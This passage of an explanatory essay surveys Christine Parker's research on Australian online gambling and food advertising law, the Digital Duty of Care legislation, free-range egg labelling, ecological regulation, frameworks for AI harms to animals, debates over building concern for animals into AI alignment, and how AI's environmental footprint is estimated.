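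The researchers gave their data to the government. The Department of Health's public consultation page, *Restricting Infant Formula Marketing in Australia*, describes the Observatory's findings. The consultation, which ran until 10 April 2026, offered three options: no regulation, a law with the same scope as the old agreement, or a law that also limits the marketing of toddler milk. The Department's *Discussion Paper* shows that the government was working towards mandatory controls.

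The University of Melbourne lists a 2026 article by Parker called *The right to a healthy online environment*. Its subtitle connects food advertising and platform regulation with "algorithmic determinants of health". The phrase adapts the public health idea that people's health depends partly on conditions they do not choose, such as housing or clean air. An automated feed may be another. Northcott and colleagues had already argued that governments should put children's right to a healthy digital food environment ahead of food companies' commercial interests.

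A right to a healthy online environment would require the government and platforms to provide one. At present, a young man who wants fewer burger advertisements has to find the correct setting himself. Platforms often place it behind several menus, and most people give up. "Healthy" is hard to define, though. The ACMA can check a casino against a list, but there is no agreed list for a healthy feed, and different users may reasonably want different things.

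### Australian law in late 2026

In July 2026 the government introduced a bill that would ban gambling advertisements on online platforms unless the user is logged in, is over 18 and can opt out, according to the Department of Social Services' *Delivering meaningful reform to reduce gambling harms* (2026). *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, notes that the bill would make online services directly liable. That is close to what Parker and her colleagues had asked for. Parliament has since passed the bill. The federal Department of Infrastructure says that most of the reforms start on 1 January 2027 and that the ACMA will enforce them, but a register for people who want to opt out of betting advertisements will come later.

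In AdNews' *Betting industry calls for Senate inquiry into gambling advertising reforms* (2026), the head of Responsible Wagering Australia, a betting industry body, called parts of the bill "draconian and overreaching". The group wanted clearer definitions, including how the rules would treat celebrities and influencers, and complained that the government had adopted none of its recommendations.

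The law is weaker than the complete ban on gambling advertising that a parliamentary committee proposed in 2023. Its exception for logged-in adults leaves targeting largely in place, because platforms get much of their targeting data from users' accounts. The Department of Infrastructure's overview of the draft bill also describes the new prohibitions as rules on wagering, which usually means betting on races and matches. BitStarz offers casino games, which the older ban covers. The wagering rules alone do not settle whether a platform is liable for advertisements like the four that Parker and her colleagues found.

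In 2024 the federal government proposed banning online marketing of unhealthy food products, but it apparently has not legislated the ban. Northcott and colleagues criticised the proposal for placing duties only on advertisers, which meant platforms would not have to let anyone monitor whether the ban was working.

On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Bill. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that the law covers social media, games, app services and AI chatbots, and requires them to protect users from seriously harmful material and conduct. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that platforms must let users turn off algorithms and that penalties can reach 5 per cent of global revenue. The law is also meant to let people sue a social media company if its platform's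 design or operation harms them.

For research like Parker's, the provisions on data may matter most. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a report on the bill before it passed, lists data access schemes among the bill's main proposals. It also lists "sock puppet identities", which are invented accounts that reveal what a platform shows to a certain kind of user. The law firm Lander & Rogers says the access is for approved researchers. If the schemes cover advertising, researchers could check a platform's records against the data volunteers donate.

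*Digital duty of care for online safety and platform accountability in Australia* (2026), from Parker's ADM+S Centre, summarises a June policy brief that called for a national platform observatory to track how algorithms target Australians. The brief also argued that the duty should cover systemic problems such as discrimination and poor access to information. The law is narrower than the brief proposed. It emphasises seriously harmful material and probably doesn't cover ordinary fast food advertising.

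Critics thought the bill already went too far. Writing for a US technology think tank, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argued in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that the bill's definitions were too broad and that a right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits. They also feared that the enforcement powers would threaten encryption. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Digital Duty of Care* warns that companies facing fines will remove lawful speech to be safe. This is a serious concern for users' posts, because it is often hard to judge which ones are harmful. It has less force against Parker's proposals on illegal gambling advertisements, because the platform takes payment for them and can check the advertiser before publishing them.

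Parker's own research on automation deals mainly with private platforms, although ADM+S also studies social services, where governments make many of the decisions. Of the eight recent works on her University of Melbourne profile, three are about online advertising, including a 2026 article on targeted advertisements for fertility treatments, and four are about AI's effects on animals or the environment. None of the eight is about automated decisions by government.

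## Bringing animals and the environment into AI regulation

### From egg cartons to ecological limits

Parker had written about farm animals for about a decade before she turned to AI's effects on them. Much of that work concerned food labels. A label such as "free-range" counts as regulation in her broad sense because shoppers who choose it are supposed to pressure farmers to keep hens differently. But shoppers cannot see the farm, so they depend on whoever decides what the label means.

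In *The Happy Hen on Your Supermarket Shelf* (2013), Parker, Carly Brunswick and Jane Kotey studied the free-range eggs sold in Australian supermarkets. They concluded that most of these eggs did not address concerns about animal welfare, the environment or public health. The label lowered shoppers' expectations, which suited supermarkets and large producers because it did not challenge industrial-scale farming.

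Australia has since defined "free range" in law. Under a national standard that took effect in 2018, hens must have meaningful and regular access to the outdoors, with no more than 10,000 hens per hectare, or one square metre of range each. An older code of practice recommended a limit of 1,500, which gives each hen nearly seven square metres. Cartons must state the density, but many shoppers will not know what density is good. Labels also do little for hens whose eggs are used in cakes and restaurant meals. In *A Public Appetite for Poultry Welfare Regulation Reform* (2018), Parker, Gyorgy Scrinis and colleagues argued that higher-welfare labels were not enough and that the law needed reform.

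With Fiona Haines, a criminologist at the University of Melbourne, Parker also developed a broader approach called ecological regulation, in which regulation should keep economic activity within ecological limits. She related it to her earlier theory in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, a 2021 handbook chapter. Responsive regulation and meta-regulation both aim to make companies meet duties that society has already placed on them. They don't address whether ecosystems can sustain the companies' activity even if every company complies.

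Suppose a river valley has twenty poultry farms, and each keeps its runoff within its permitted limit. Their combined runoff might still kill the fish. Separate rules for separate problems can also conflict. For example, moving hens indoors may reduce runoff but make the hens' lives worse.

Ecological regulation is harder to apply than an enforcement pyramid. A regulator with a limit for the whole valley must still decide which farms should shrink. Parker's cartel research showed that even businesses that have broken the law strongly resist a regulator that lacks political support. An agency that told law-abiding farms to produce less would probably meet even more resistance.

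### Five kinds of harm

Parker leads an ADM+S project on automated decision-making, ecosystems and relationships between species, according to a speaker biography from George Washington University. Her main co-author on work about animals is Simon Coghlan, a moral philosopher and veterinarian at the University of Melbourne.

Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, set out a framework of five categories for identifying the ways AI can harm animals. They adapted it from the work of David Fraser, an animal welfare scientist who classified the harms people cause to animals. Fraser observed that people easily overlook unintended and distant harms, although these can be larger than deliberate ones.

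| Category | What it covers | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, illegal or condemned | People use AI to harm animals in ways that society rejects | Poachers hack tracking data that conservationists collect on endangered animals |
| Intentional, legal or accepted | AI serves a lawful practice that harms animals | Smart traps recognise feral animals and spray them with poison |
| Unintentional and direct | AI harms animals while doing something else, through neglect or error | A self-driving car fails to recognise a small animal on the road |
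| Unintentional and indirect | AI changes the environment, or how people treat and regard animals | Mining and electricity generation for AI destroy habitat |
| Foregone benefits | People fail to develop or use AI that would help animals | Drug companies neglect AI for veterinary medicine because other work pays better |

Some of these examples have already occurred in some form. When Volvo tested self-driving technology in Australia, software trained in the northern hemisphere could not interpret the way kangaroos hop. Others are predictions. Coghlan and Parker drew on a non-exhaustive review of research published up to mid-2022, supplemented by journalism, so the framework helps people look for harms but does not show how common they are.

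The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. In 2015 the Western Australian government used data from a scientific tag to locate a great white shark, a protected species, and ordered it killed to protect swimmers. Coghlan and Parker discuss this case under illegal or condemned harms, although the government was following its own policy. The classification matters because Coghlan and Parker suggest different legal responses to different kinds of harm.

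Coghlan and Parker limit the framework to AI that is narrow, meaning built for specific purposes, and not sentient. This excludes human-level AI and any harm to AI itself. The limit was a reasonable way to keep the subject manageable when they submitted the paper in 2022. General-purpose chatbots have since spread widely, and Coghlan and Parker cover them in later work.

### The framework in a poultry shed

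An egg producer could install cameras and microphones in a shed of 30,000 hens. Software would monitor the birds for coughing, track how much they eat and add medicine to their water when it detects illness. The producer could then employ fewer people. Coghlan and Parker discuss most of these aspects of automated farming, though they do not work through a case like this.

The obvious danger is that the software will make mistakes. It might miss signs of disease if its developers trained it on a different breed. Many machine-learning systems also produce outputs that people cannot explain, so the producer might not discover a wrong dose until the hens fell ill. One breakdown could harm all 30,000 birds at once. These are unintentional direct harms, and the producer has a financial reason to prevent them.

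That reason no longer applies when the system works as intended but makes closer confinement profitable. Early detection of disease could let the producer keep more hens in the same space. Crowding them would be a deliberate decision, and the law might well permit it. Someone could also cause illegal harm by hacking the controls.

The indirect harms would take longer to appear. Workers who rarely enter the shed lose the skill of reading the birds' behaviour, and hens that rarely see people become more stressed when someone comes in. The software may also change what the industry means by welfare. If it measures coughing, appetite and egg production, a producer may come to treat good scores as proof that the hens live well. AI systems can also reinforce false impressions of farming, much as the egg cartons did, by showing images of free-range animals when most farmed animals are kept in factory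 farms.

As for foregone benefits, the money and expertise could have gone into developing plant-based proteins that reduce the demand for eggs.

Whether the hens are worse off overall depends partly on what makes an animal's life go well. Coghlan and Parker describe three theories. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so they might approve of the shed if the software kept the birds healthy and calm. Desire theorists would ask whether the hens get what they want. Objective list theorists think that some activities, such as play and social contact, are good in themselves, so they could condemn a comfortable shed that prevented them. Coghlan and Parker do not choose between the theories, but they expect people to agree about most of the severe harms, since a shed that causes distress and prevents natural behaviour is bad on all three.

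Coghlan and Parker cite Marian Stamp Dawkins, an animal welfare scientist who thinks it is too early to know whether smart farming will help or harm animals overall. They are more pessimistic than she is, because the industry that pays for the technology mainly wants higher output. Their worry that machines will replace a farmer's intimate knowledge of animals seems more justified for a small dairy herd than for this shed, where nobody knows 30,000 hens individually and a microphone may pick up a cough that a worker would miss.

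Coghlan and Parker suggest using criminal cruelty, animal welfare and environmental laws to deal with intentional harms. Design standards could deal with accidental direct harms. Indirect harms may need new monitoring schemes, and sometimes a decision not to build the system. Coghlan and Parker doubt that ethical principles, self-regulation and risk assessment will be enough by themselves. But cruelty law usually exempts standard farming practices, so it would not stop the producer from adding hens up to the legal limit. Preventing that would require changing farming law, even if AI law also changed.

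### Should the framework include benefits?

Leonie Bossert, an ethicist who also writes about AI and animals, objected in 2023 that the framework focused too much on harm. She worried that it might encourage a "reductionist perspective" in which an animal's life goes well as long as nothing bad happens to it, and she proposed a framework of harms and benefits. The original framework's category of foregone benefits only partly answers her objection, because it mostly concerns AI that would prevent existing harms, such as software that replaces animal experiments, rather than AI that would give animals something good they have never had.

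In *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2024) agreed that a benefits framework would be valuable but defended starting with harms. They had defined harm to include the absence of good things, so a hen that never gets to forage is harmed even if she feels no pain. They also argued that the duty not to harm applies to more people. A company that makes delivery drones may have no particular duty to improve the lives of birds, but it should still avoid injuring them. They added that too much talk of benefits could help developers promote AI on farms before anyone has examined the risks.

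The argument about duties assumes that failing to help is less serious than harming. Coghlan and Parker acknowledge that utilitarians may deny this. If self-driving cars could save millions of animals from being run over, a utilitarian would consider failing to build them about as serious as causing the deaths.

Coghlan and Parker also had a practical reason for concentrating on harm. Governments increasingly regulate AI by requiring companies to assess risks, and a list of harms to animals fits easily into such an assessment. Their main example was a draft of the European Union's AI Act that would have made providers of high-risk systems consider risks to the environment as well as to people. The final Act, adopted in June 2024, limits this assessment to health, safety and fundamental rights. The producer of the poultry software would therefore not have to consider the hens under that provision,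 even if the software counted as high-risk.

### What AI ethics guidelines leave out

Organisations that write ethical guidelines for AI are not bound by existing law, so they could include animals more easily than legislators can, but they rarely do. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, a post on an effective altruism forum, summarises two studies of this. In 2021 Andrea Owe and Seth Baum examined 77 AI ethics courses, more than 200 academic papers and 73 statements of principles, and found that animals received little and inconsistent moral consideration. In 2026 Coghlan, Parker and Lederman examined a newer set of guidelines from governments, companies and standards bodies, and found that the guidelines virtually never mentioned animals.

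The newer result suggests that several years of academic argument had changed little in official documents. One exception is the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which mentions "non-human welfare" in a list of risks, although a mention does not oblige a company to do much. A developer could also train a model to consider animals without any guideline requiring it. Researchers would have to test the models to find out whether developers do so.

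### How much concern for animals should AI have?

Coghlan and Parker's most recent debate is about what developers should aim for in such training. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions, preferences or values. Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, object that this leaves out most beings whose interests matter morally, because most are animals. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing helped start the modern animal movement, is a co-author.

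Their argument starts from the modest principle that people should prevent harm to animals when doing so requires no significant sacrifice. Developers therefore have strong reasons to give AI systems at least a basic concern for animal welfare. For example, if someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of mice, it could recommend sealing the gaps in the walls before it suggests glue traps, which kill slowly. The user would still get rid of the mice, and the developer would lose almost nothing.

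In a 2026 commentary, Coghlan and Parker answered that a basic level of concern is sometimes insufficient. The poultry shed shows how this could happen. Giving the hens more space costs money, so an AI system told to maximise egg production would leave them crowded if it protected animals only when protection was cheap. The modest principle therefore protects animals least in the industries where people harm the most of them.

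Moret, Tse, Soenke Ziesche and Singer replied later that year. In the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, they explain that they proposed a basic level for pragmatic reasons, not as a limit in principle. They agree that the right level can vary with how people use a system. They argue that taking animals' interests seriously requires developers to go beyond the basic level as this becomes feasible and desirable.

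Both sides therefore want more than basic concern in the long run, and they disagree mostly about how soon to demand it. Pragmatists can point to the resistance stronger demands would meet. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* describes full alignment as accepting significant trade-offs in other goals to avoid harming any sentient being, and says it is hard to achieve widely at present because of institutional and cultural resistance. A modest request is more likely to succeed, and a company that has accepted it may find the next step easier.

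But "feasible and desirable" leaves open who decides when that point has come. If developers decide, they can always conclude that the time is not right. Parker's research on companies gives reason to worry about this, since most large Australian businesses adopted only the easy parts of a compliance system. An incremental approach would be more convincing with a timetable, or with an outside body that could require the next step.

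### The Singapore proposal

Parker and Coghlan's next paper deals with such outside control. NUS Law's *Accepted Papers* lists it for a conference on AI governance and liability at the National University of Singapore, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Artificial Intelligence*, which takes place on 10 and 11 December 2026. In their submission, *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals*, they describe a framework that they are still developing. It covers four domains:

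- **Industrial farming**, where AI can monitor and automate the care of billions of land and sea animals, with less human oversight.
- **Automated vehicles**, including cars, trucks, delivery robots and drones, which may kill or protect animals depending on their design.
- **General-purpose systems** such as chatbots and digital assistants, which can repeat prejudices against animals or, when they shop for a user, choose animal-friendly products.
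- **AI designed for animals**, for use in conservation, healthcare and communication between species.

The law in these areas is absent or limited, so Parker and Coghlan begin with ethics. They combine several moral theories with principles from AI ethics and with research on how animals interact with computers. They then propose four legal steps:

1. The law recognises that animals have a legitimate interest in how people develop and use AI.
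2. AI governance includes elements of risk assessment centred on animals.
3. The law ensures that developers and users of AI show responsibility and care for animals.
4. Governments create permanent institutions to represent animals and their interests in AI governance.

They look for openings in AI law and in existing industry rules, such as those on car safety and farm animal welfare. This is sensible, because a car regulator already tests how vehicles respond to obstacles and could add animals to the test. In the poultry shed, the second step would require the software company to examine how its product affects the hens before selling it, and the third would give the company continuing duties after the sale.

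The fourth step matters most for enforcement. In *The Open Corporation*, Parker relied on customers, employees and neighbours to contest a company's decisions. Hens cannot complain or go to court, so unless somebody acts on their behalf, a company could neglect its duties to them without hearing any objection. The submission does not settle who would choose these representatives or whether they could block a product. The representatives would also have to decide what a good life for a hen is, which the 2023 framework avoided.

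### Measuring AI's environmental footprint

AI also affects animals away from farms and self-driving cars. Coghlan and Parker point to the energy and water that data centres use, the mining of minerals for hardware, and the toxic waste from discarded devices. Two papers Parker published in 2025 concern how to estimate AI's environmental footprint. Regulators need estimates to set limits and check whether companies meet them, but the results depend heavily on what the estimates include.

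Suppose, for example, that a company uses 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train a model. If the model produces 100 billion replies before the company retires it, training adds half a watt-hour to the footprint of each reply. If it produces only 10 billion, training adds five watt-hours. Nobody knows the final number of replies while the model is in use. The company also knows far more than outsiders about how much electricity it uses and how many people use the model, so regulators face much the same problem of observability as they do with online advertising.

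Other parts of the footprint are harder to attribute to AI. Chatbots may share a data centre's buildings and cooling with email and video, and chip factories and mines supply many industries. It is also unclear which effects of using AI to count. Coghlan and Parker point out that AI can help companies find fossil fuels and sell more goods through personalised advertising. An estimate limited to the data centre would omit these effects, but including them would require guessing what people would have done without AI.

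Whether a company appears to be improving can depend on what the regulator measures. If a developer halves the electricity needed for each reply and use then grows fivefold, energy per reply falls by 50 per cent, but total consumption rises to two and a half times its earlier level. Efficiency standards reward the fall in energy per reply, but ecological regulation has to account for total consumption, because ecosystems respond to the total.

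Carbon accounting involves a similar choice. A company can report the emissions from the local grid electricity its data centre uses, or deduct renewable electricity it has bought elsewhere. The second figure may be close to zero even if the local grid runs on coal. A rule based on the second figure would encourage companies to buy renewable power, but might have little effect on where they build data centres.

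The EU's final AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Energy figures are easier to compare than damage to habitat, but they can mislead a regulator who cares about wildlife. The harm from water use, unlike the warming from carbon dioxide, depends on where it happens. Using a million litres may matter little in a wet region but dry out a wetland elsewhere. A developer could lower its energy figure by choosing a cooling system that uses less electricity but more water, and so do more damage to a nearby wetland.
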